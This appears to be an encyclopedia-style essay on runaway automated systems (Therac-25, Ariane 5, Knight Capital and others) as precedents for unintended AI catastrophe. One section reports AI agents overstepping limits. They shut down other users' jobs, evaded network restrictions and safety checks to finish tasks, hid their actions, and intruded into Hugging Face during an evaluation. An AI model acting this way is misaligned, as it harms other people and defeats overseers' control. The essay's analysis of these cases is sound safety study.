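# Runaway automated systems as precedents for AI catastrophe without intent

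## What a runaway automated system is

A runaway automated system is one that keeps acting, at speed or scale, in a way its operators do not want and cannot promptly stop. Such failures have occurred in radiotherapy machines, a rocket, share-trading software, computer networks, airliners, power grids and security products. In most of these cases nobody meant any harm. The software carried out its instructions in circumstances that its designers had not foreseen or had not tested, and the damage went far beyond anything the system was for. Researchers who study the risks of AI are interested in these failures because they disagree about whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe when nobody, and nothing in the system, was trying to bring one about.

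A runaway has three elements: a wrong action, something that multiplies it, and a failure to stop it in time. Suppose two colleagues are on holiday, both with mailboxes that automatically answer every incoming message, and one writes to the other. Each automatic reply triggers another, and the exchange goes on through the night. The wrong action is trivial, a single unneeded e-mail, but the loop multiplies it and nobody stops it because both owners are away. Mail programs now commonly label automatic replies so that other programs will not answer them, which stops the loop after the first automatic reply.

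The wrong action can come from a fault or from a badly set goal. Many of the faults in these cases were dormant, meaning they did no harm, sometimes for years, until some condition triggered them. With a badly set goal, the program works as written and the instruction is the problem. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents (AI models that plan and act with software tools to complete a task) back to the people who run them, gives the example of an agent told to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. That instruction doesn't rule out pestering them. A program may also lack a stopping condition, the test for whether its task is done.

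Speed is the simplest multiplier. The number of machines also matters, since a thousand machines with the same software will make the same mistake. Backups identical to the original can fail for the same reason. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several copies at once because they are alike. The multiplier in the e-mail example is positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Positive feedback also drives epidemics of self-copying programs. People usually describe the growth of these epidemics by its doubling time, the time it takes the number of infected machines to double.

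Whether anyone stops the process in time depends on two durations. Time to damage runs from the first wrong action to serious or irreversible harm. Response time is what people or safeguards need to detect the trouble, diagnose it, decide, and carry out a stop. Designers who expect a short time to damage build the stop into the system. An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible unless set conditions hold, and a circuit breaker halts activity that crosses a limit. Containment keeps a failing system's effects within a boundary, though the failure itself may continue. Some runaways end without deliberate defence because of a self-limiting factor, such as an empty bank account. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of its own software. In its account of the case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that without controls inside the firm,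 speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event" (quoted in Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*).

### Harm without intent, and the mixed cases

An attack differs from a runaway in that someone intends the harm, but the two can look the same to the victim. A flood of traffic blocks a server whether a vandal or a faulty program sends it. *Who Owns This Agent?* therefore sorts harm by AI agents according to what the operator intended. Where the operator intended no harm, the paper distinguishes failures that arose in the agent, which can misinterpret a goal, in the operator's configuration, or in the environment, where text from outside can redirect an otherwise harmless agent. Failures from the environment can still involve intent, because the person who planted the text may have meant harm even though the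 operator did not.

In 1988 a graduate student deliberately released the Morris worm, a self-copying program, but by the usual account he did not mean it to disable the computers it reached. The most useful question seems to be whether anybody intended the damage, not whether somebody started the program deliberately. By that test, the Morris worm is a runaway, although it began with a trespass. A worm written to destroy data is an attack, even if it spreads further than its author planned.

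Few reported AI failures have involved malice. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some malicious intent in 8. Three involved social media users or creators who manipulated AI systems into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech, two were hacks, and one was a fake video of a public official. The other two are odd choices: a video-game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and bots that fought over edits on Wikipedia. The sample is small, includes only what people chose to report, and predates agents that can act on live computer systems, so the share of under 10% is a poor guide to the present.

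People can be to blame for a catastrophe they did not intend. The essay *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* objects that the word "accident" suggests an unpredictable event, when the people involved may have seen the risk and taken it for their own benefit. The objection also applies to several of the historical cases, in which investigators found that people had failed to act on warnings. Catastrophes without intent can result from pure surprise, negligence or conscious risk-taking, which call for different remedies.

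### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow offered the best-known explanation of why some systems fail badly when no single part does. He placed systems on two axes, interactive complexity and coupling, and introduced both with the example of a missed job interview. The coffee pot cracks, and the applicant, now late, rushes out and leaves the keys inside the flat. The spare key is on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and there is a bus strike. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *Normal Accidents*, each failure was trivial and had a backup, and Perrow blames the structure of the situation rather than any of the failures.

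Interactive complexity allows a problem with a coffee pot to interact with a bus strike. Complex interactions are sequences of events that nobody planned, or that designers planned but operators rarely encounter. Operators often cannot see or understand them as they happen. In linear interactions, steps follow one another in an expected order. Coupling affects what happens after failures interact. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack. Designers must include any buffers beforehand because nobody can improvise them. In the interview example, the candidate must arrive at a fixed time. If the employer could see the candidate at any time that day, the same failures would make the candidate lose only a morning.

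Complexity and coupling vary independently. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam as an example of a linear system with tight coupling, and a university as a complex system with loose coupling, where a substitute can take an absent teacher's class. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expects them to have what he calls normal accidents or system accidents. He calls them normal because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." At the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, four failures came together. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could have handled any of them alone. Perrow concludes that extra safeguards add parts, which can create new ways for parts to interact.

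Perrow applies the term "normal accident" sparingly. He excludes the Challenger shuttle, the Bhopal chemical release and Chernobyl because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Bourrier (2011) likewise notes that the theory fits very few accidents. So a runaway need not be a normal accident. Some of the best-known runaways began with a single defect that a better test would have caught, which Perrow would class as a component failure. Coupling matters in nearly all of them, because tight coupling lets a small defect cause a large loss before anyone can step in.

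High reliability theory, the rival view, began with the study of organisations that fail less often than expected. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates the research to the mid-1980s at Berkeley. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described three such organisations in 1991: the US air traffic control system, the Navy's aircraft carriers and a Californian power company. All three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology far more reliably than theory predicted. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later listed the habits behind such records, including a preoccupation with small failures, a reluctance to accept simple explanations and a readiness to defer to expertise over rank. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of the underlying belief,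 that good design and management can compensate for well-known human frailties.

The two schools disagree about who should decide in an emergency. Perrow argues that tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only those at the top see the whole system, while complexity calls for local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unusual combination of small failures. He doubts that an organisation can have both. High reliability theorists answer that it can, if the centre sets goals and culture and leaves decisions to local staff. Perrow, who is not neutral, reports that Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found high reliability theory inadequate. Williams and Yampolskiy favour a reconciliation by Shrivastava and colleagues, which considers how organisations change over time. Good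 organisations delay accidents but slowly drift away from their own procedures, and an accident that is inevitable in the very long run may not matter for a system used for only thirty years.

The high reliability argument is weaker for runaway automation because much of what the admired organisations do well is notice trouble early and adjust, and software can finish its damage before anyone notices. Safety then depends on measures put in place beforehand, such as testing, limits and automatic stops. Min and Borch add that most of the organisations in this literature are public bodies, often monopolies, with little competitive pressure to cut corners. They also argue that both schools treat a system as if it were isolated from its surroundings, which poorly describes an automated market, where one firm's output is another firm's input.

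### Reckless misalignment

Recklessness lies between intending a harm and causing it by honest mistake, without seeing the risk. A reckless person sees a serious risk and goes ahead for the sake of something else, like a driver who speeds through a village to catch a train. By analogy, reckless misalignment is an AI's readiness to accept serious harm as a side effect of its task, without seeking power or intending the harm.

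Existing classifications cover runaway automated systems but rarely name them. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of a report on the safety of advanced AI, separates mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. The historical runaways are all either mistakes or what the summary calls structural risks, in which several systems interact and no single one is at fault. Reckless behaviour would count as misalignment, although the word often suggests something more strategic. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that people use "misalignment" for behaviours that differ greatly in seriousness and purpose.

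The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a safety report on its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job on a shared server. It shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions, and when it succeeded, it downloaded data that shortened its assigned task. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the severe incidents were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, not to pursue an unrelated hidden goal.

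It is less clear how much the word "reckless" should imply here. Anthropic uses it loosely for a model that ignores common-sense or explicit safety constraints, and generally does not mean it as a claim about the model's internal reasoning. Yet analysis of the model's internal activity during such episodes found representations of rule violation and concealment, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a successor, Mythos 5, was aware of crossing lines as it did so. That is closer to ordinary recklessness than to a dormant fault, though representing an action as breaking a rule falls short of weighing its harm. In a few cases, early versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done, which "careless shortcut" does not describe well. The later record is milder. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions,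 again to complete the user's task.

OpenAI gave a similar account of its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's technical report described the actions as an unintended by-product of attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. These accounts come from the developers, who have some reason to call their systems "overeager" rather than something worse.

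People who worry about reckless misalignment cite runaway automation because it lets them argue without the much-disputed premise that an AI system would come to seek power. Knight Capital's software ruined the firm without seeking anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point, that some mechanisms of dangerous AI behaviour need no malevolence. It adds that an argument ending in human extinction or permanent collapse must also explain how the behaviour leads to harm on that scale, why the barriers fail, and why recovery is impossible. No historical runaway has come close to meeting those conditions.

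### The main cases

Nine failures between 1985 and 2024 show how varied the multipliers have been.

| Year | System | What multiplied the effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | Therac-25 radiotherapy machine | The same software controlled a powerful beam at several hospitals, with no hardware interlock behind it | Massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died |
| 1988 | Morris worm | Each infected computer infected others, often repeatedly | Thousands of computers slowed or became unusable |
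| 1996 | Ariane 5 rocket, first flight | The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way | Loss of the rocket and its satellites within a minute of launch |
| 2003 | Slammer worm | Copying with an early doubling time of under ten seconds | Infection of most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes |
| 2003 | Power grid in the north-eastern US and Canada | Each line that shut down pushed its load onto others | About 50 million people without electricity |
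| 2010 | US share markets (the "flash crash") | Automated traders reacted to one another's trades | A fall of about $1 trillion in market value in under half an hour, most of which the market soon recovered |
| 2012 | Knight Capital's trading software | Millions of orders at machine speed | A loss of more than $460 million in 45 minutes |
| 2018–19 | MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX | Repeated nose-down commands on the strength of one faulty sensor | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
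| 2024 | CrowdStrike security update | Near-simultaneous delivery of one faulty file to millions of machines | Crashes on about 8.5 million Windows computers |

### How to test an analogy

The fact that Knight Capital's software and an AI agent are both computer programs doesn't support any conclusion about either. An analogy supports a conclusion about a new case only if the causes that produced the outcome in the old case are also present in the new one, and nothing in the new case cancels them. Different conclusions depend on different causes, so an analogy has to be tested against a particular conclusion.

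In the trading cases, people did not stop the failing program in time because the time to damage was shorter than the response time. This did not depend on what the program was computing or how sophisticated it was, so the same conclusion applies to an AI agent that can do serious harm in minutes when its overseers need an hour to respond. Past runaways are weaker evidence that damage from an AI agent will stay limited. They stopped partly because of self-limiting factors, such as a firm running out of money or a worm congesting the network it was spreading through. Those limits held because the programs could not look for a way round them. An AI agent may show adaptive behaviour, changing its method in response to obstacles while keeping its goal, and then the old limits may not hold. But an agent that can change course might also notice that something has gone wrong and stop, which Knight's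 software could not do.

Perrow also warns that after an accident, investigators find conditions A and B and blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident, so investigators may miss a decisive condition C. He notes that after Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a disaster did not coincide in any of them. The cases in the table are there because they went wrong, so they are good evidence that a mechanism exists and can run to the end, but poor evidence of how often it does. Estimating the frequency would require data on trading programs, software updates and control systems that had the same weaknesses and never caused trouble, and few people write reports about those.

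## Dormant faults in Therac-25 and Ariane 5

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987, inherited much of its software from earlier machines that had hurt nobody. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996 because of a fault that had done no harm in its predecessor, Ariane 4. In both systems, a wrong value in a computer's memory led directly to a wrong physical action, with no independent device to block it.

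### A radiotherapy machine without its interlocks

A medical accelerator destroys tumours with a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam to a safe strength and the electrons enter the patient directly. For deeper ones, the beam strikes a target that converts it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position holds a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam should never be on there. If the beam is at X-ray strength while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient gets far too much radiation. *Turntable Positioning*, a technical sidebar to the main investigation of the accidents, treats this as the basic hazard of all machines that combine the two modes.

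In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They had no direct access to the manufacturer's development records, and there was never an official investigation of the accidents, so some of what follows is incomplete.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 after making the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner. Those two machines were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience. Both could work without the computer, and both kept the usual hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all of those safeguards. The software both positioned the turntable and checked its position. One programmer had written the code over several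 years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and left very little documentation. AECL engineers also borrowed Therac-20 routines for electron mode.

In 1983 AECL left software errors out of its safety analysis, reasoning that testing had reduced them. The analysis still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines. The table lists the six known overdoses. Doses are in rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

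| Date | Place | Patient | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Woman of 61, after breast cancer surgery | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Loss of the breast and of the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Woman of 40 with cervical cancer | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; death from the cancer in November |
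| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Woman, treatment at the hip | Unknown, probably much lower | Chronic ulcer and skin grafts; survived |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Man, after removal of a tumour from his back | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; death from complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Man with skin cancer on the face | Over 4,000; 25,000 in AECL's own test | Death on 1 May 1986 |
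| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Man with a terminal cancer | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April, with complications from the overdose |

Leveson and Turner name no patients. *Fatal Dose*, a narrative account, identifies the first as Katie Yarborough.

### Eight seconds at the console

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for "e" for electrons. This was a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return to move through the remaining fields. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

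Several programs ran at the same time in the Therac-25's computer and exchanged information through shared variables, with no real synchronisation between them. Such a design is open to race conditions, in which the result depends on which program reaches a variable first. In Tyler, according to the explanation that AECL gave the regulator and Leveson and Turner clarified, the sequence was roughly this:

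1. The keyboard program stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. One byte determined the beam settings and the other determined the turntable position.
2. The data-entry routine read the first byte, loaded the settings for X-rays, and began to set the machine's bending magnets. This took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds a timing subroutine was supposed to look for edits. It ran several times, but because of a programming error it looked only on its first run. The operator made her correction later than that, and the data-entry routine never registered it.
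4. A separate program read the other byte, which did contain the correction, and turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. When the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine checked whether the operator had finished. The variable it used showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, so the routine moved on to the next phase and did not run again.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, so neither a target nor a filter was in the beam's path. The software appears to have had no check that compared the two settings. The treatment would have been normal if the operator had taken longer than eight seconds to make the edit, or had made no edit. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before that day.

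The dose took less than a second. It saturated the detectors that should have measured it, so the console displayed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and the operator pressed the key to proceed. She couldn't see or hear the patient, because that day the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again.

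After a second patient suffered the same injury three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. He worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could reproduce the malfunction. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he couldn't reproduce it, and he succeeded only after Hager explained how quickly he had to type.

The University of Chicago's Therac-20 provided something close to a controlled experiment. It blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students used it, then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that certain editing sequences caused the failures, and that the Therac-20 contained the same bug as the Therac-25. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 prevented the beam from turning on, so the bug blew fuses and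 tripped breakers but injured no one. This is strong evidence that the Therac-25's missing interlock mattered more than the bug. It also suggests how the interlock came to look unnecessary, because the Therac-20 had no overdoses and nobody had traced its blown fuses to the software, so its safety record gave AECL no reason to distrust the code.

### A counter that returned to zero

The last overdose had a different cause. On 17 January 1987, an operator in Yakima turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment and then gave the command to return it for treatment.

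While the machine waited for that command, the software repeated a set-up routine, several hundred times for a typical patient. Each pass added one to a counter. Another program checked the turntable's position unless the counter was zero, which meant that no check was needed. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

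The operator's command came during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the mirror position. That position has no dose detector, since no beam should be on there, and the console displayed no dose. The machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 86 rads. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value instead of adding to it.

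Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose eighteen months earlier. Nobody has established the cause of the Marietta accident or the first Yakima accident. Leveson and Turner think other race conditions are possible, given the quality of the code.

The Yakima accident shows that the Therac-25 had more than one dangerous bug. AECL already knew the cause of the Tyler overdoses, but a different software fault caused the accident at Yakima. An AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler, which the company had not yet installed, would have prevented it. One of these changes was a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single high pulse, regardless of any software error.

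### Error messages and disbelief

When the Therac-25 detected a problem, it either suspended treatment, which required a full reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could resume by pressing a single key, up to five times. According to the sidebar *The Operator Interface*, many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not mention them. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant a dose that was either too high or too low. At one clinic, the machine reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most had nothing to do with safety, and operators normally responded by pressing the key. One of the operators involved testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

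In June 1985 the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers answered three days later that it could not. After the Hamilton accident, the company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It couldn't reproduce the fault, but it modified the switch and told hospitals that the change improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude".

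The letter containing that figure helped persuade staff in Yakima to rule out the accelerator when a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985. They considered her heating pad instead, and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the stripes. On 24 February 1986, AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then the company had dealt with the Hamilton injury and received notice of a lawsuit from the Marietta patient. The Tyler physicist recalls AECL telling him much the same in March 1986.

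In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device, separate from the computer, to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November and also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment. AECL turned down the device and, instead of ending treatment after a malfunction, reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. In April 1986, after the second Tyler accident, it wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the hazard. In February 1987, after the sixth accident, regulators in both countries had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use. AECL's eventual corrections included the single-pulse circuit and the separate turntable sensor. The FDA extended its procedures to cover software, but Leveson (2017) writes in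 *The Therac-25* that similar accidents have continued, some involving operators who could not see or react to an error message.

### A number too large for Ariane 5

Ariane 5 lifted off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. Within 40 seconds of the start of the ignition sequence, it swerved and broke up. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the independent Inquiry Board chaired by Lions (1996) traced the loss to the conversion of one number.

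The Ariane 5 rocket navigated with an inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement and sent the data to the main computer. The main computer steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 the engineers had let it run on for about 40 seconds of flight, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it without a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The project kept it anyway, presumably because nobody wanted to alter software that worked. (Unused code left in place was also part of Knight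 Capital's loss in 2012.)

The alignment function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767, so a larger value would cause an error. On Ariane 4 the value could not reach that limit in the time available, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

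The programmers' analysis found seven variables that could cause such an error, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under an 80% target and partly because they thought those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had tested this belief against a trajectory. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

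At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the value exceeded the limit in the standby unit, and its computer shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. The main computer could not switch to the stopped standby unit, and it processed a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data. It then commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The nozzles swung to their limits, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and at about 39 seconds aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as designed. The alignment function would have ended by itself about ten seconds after the first shutdown.

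The error destroyed the rocket only because the specification required the unit's processor to stop after any exception, meaning an error that interrupts normal execution. Stopping makes sense when a component fails at random, because the standby unit will probably still be healthy, but it does not help when both units have the same design error. The Board noted that the shutdown switched off two healthy units, which could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. It blamed a culture that considered only random hardware failures and treated software as correct until shown to be faulty, and it recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct.

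A test could have found the fault. The project originally planned to include the real reference units in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it replaced the units with software models, partly because the test signals had limited precision and partly because the units were thought to have already qualified on their own. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it was risky to assume that equipment proven on Ariane 4 would work on Ariane 5.

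### Reuse, independent checks and the chance to step in

Engineers reasonably count reused software's record of successful operation in its favour, but that record is evidence only about the conditions in which the software ran. The Therac-25 lacked the protective hardware of earlier machines, and Ariane 5 flew a faster trajectory than Ariane 4. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system, so examining the software alone cannot establish it.

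Leveson and Turner describe the Therac-25 as unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. Ariane 5 is closer to the usual pattern, since its inertial reference units shut down exactly as their specification required. Carefully comparing the code with the specification might have exposed the Therac-25's faults if AECL had written a proper specification, but it would have missed the main problem on Ariane 5.

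Neither the Therac-25 nor Ariane 5 had an independent check where it needed one. The Therac-25 relied on software to catch the software's own mistakes. Ariane 5 had a backup, but it was identical to the primary system, so the same fault disabled both in a common-mode failure. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked because they were separate from the software and did not share its faults.

Nobody could have saved Ariane 5 after the first reference unit failed. Two seconds was too short for a person to diagnose the fault, and the units could not restart in flight because recalculating the attitude was too difficult. The opportunities to prevent the failure came years earlier, in the specification and the tests. A single Therac-25 overdose in Tyler took a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to react. But the machine then paused, and in Hamilton the operator resumed treatment four times.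 AECL, the hospitals or the regulators could have withdrawn the machines during the more than nineteen months between the first overdose and the last.

Neither case fits the full definition of a runaway. Each Therac-25 burst ended on its own, and the next one started only when a person pressed a key. The harm grew from one patient to six because people left the machines in service. Ariane 5 comes closer, since it acted very fast and nobody could stop it. But the error caused only one wrong manoeuvre in one vehicle, which was destroyed within seconds, before it could multiply.

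## Knight Capital's program without a stopping condition

Knight Capital filled share orders for stockbrokers, and in 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs responded to 212 small customer orders by sending millions of orders to the stock exchanges. After 45 minutes the firm held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and the error cost it more than $460 million. Unlike Ariane 5's software, Knight's program kept running long enough to multiply the error, and people at the firm watched it happen.

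The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old order type and a reused flag

Brokers often split a share order, because one exchange may not have enough shares on offer and a large order can move the price. At Knight, a program called SMARS received a "parent" order from another part of the firm's systems and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten child orders of 100. Its stopping condition compared the number of shares bought so far with the number the customer had ordered.

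Power Peg was an old way of handling a parent order. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account that draws partly on former insiders, a market maker (a trader who continually offers to buy and sell) could use it to hold an offer at a fixed price. By design, SMARS placed the order again each time it filled, and stopped only when the total number of filled shares reached a very large limit.

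Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. According to the insider account, the tests for Power Peg started to fail and somebody deleted them because nobody used the feature any more. The SEC does not mention deleted tests, but it agrees that Power Peg could still start and no longer had a working count to stop it. The fault did no harm for seven years.

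Power Peg came back into use because of a new trading scheme, the Retail Liquidity Program, which the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to launch on 1 August 2012. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) describes the scheme as partly an attempt to win back small investors' orders from firms like Knight. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. To switch the new function on, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. According to the insider account, the message format had no unused flags left. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, which would have removed the flag's old meaning. Until it had done so on every server, the effect of a "yes" depended on which version of the software received it.

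Knight began copying the new code to the eight SMARS servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The insider account instead describes ten servers and a script that skipped a machine under maintenance and then reported success. It also puts Knight's final positions at $7.65 billion, $1 billion more than the SEC's figures total, so its details need some caution. In both accounts, one server still had Power Peg and lacked the new function.

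A later article in Fortune (2012) reports that Knight had taken part in successful tests of the exchange's scheme. Tests on an updated server could not have shown that another server was out of date. The article also notes that exchanges usually try a new platform on a few stocks first, but NYSE launched this one all at once.

### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg kept sending child orders as the exchanges filled them, because the function that should have counted the filled shares was no longer in the right place. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

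The 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Each parent order produced roughly 19,000 executions on average. Bloomberg News, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that the old software multiplied trades by one thousand, which suggests a fixed factor. The SEC describes no such factor. Without a count of filled shares to stop the program, the number of trades depended on how quickly the exchanges filled the orders and how long Knight stayed connected.

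Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It was "short" by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Its own trading had moved many of the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

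There are two explanations of how Knight's program lost money. Before anyone outside the firm knew the cause, The Register (2012) described a program that bought at the higher quoted price and instantly sold at the lower one, up to 40 times a second, losing 15 cents a share each time in the case of the utility Exelon. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, suggests instead that Knight pushed prices up by buying and then had to sell the shares back for less. The second explanation fits the SEC's findings better, because the SEC attributes the loss to billions of dollars of one-sided positions, which a program that sold whatever it had just bought would not have built up. The loss was about 7% of the value of those positions, which is plausible for a firm that had to reverse trades that had moved prices.

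The table spreads the SEC's totals evenly over the 45 minutes.

| Quantity | Total | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
| Positions, bought and short together | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

Trading was less even than this. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced cite an analysis of NYSE trading volume that morning. Volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. It peaked at six times the average at 9:58, then fell sharply and was almost normal by 10:15. So the damage probably built up slowly at first, and much of it may have happened well before the end of the 45 minutes.

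### Why nobody stopped it

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, some customers' orders for pre-market trading triggered automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Although the e-mails named the faulty feature, nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

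People noticed the problem quickly once trading started, and the delay came after they had noticed. Senior staff saw a large position growing at the open, and the head of the NYSE said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes". Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts the first call at about 9:35.

Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened and could not block orders. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching the screen had to know them. With so much trading, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The unwanted shares were collecting in account 33, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly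 tell where the new ones came from.

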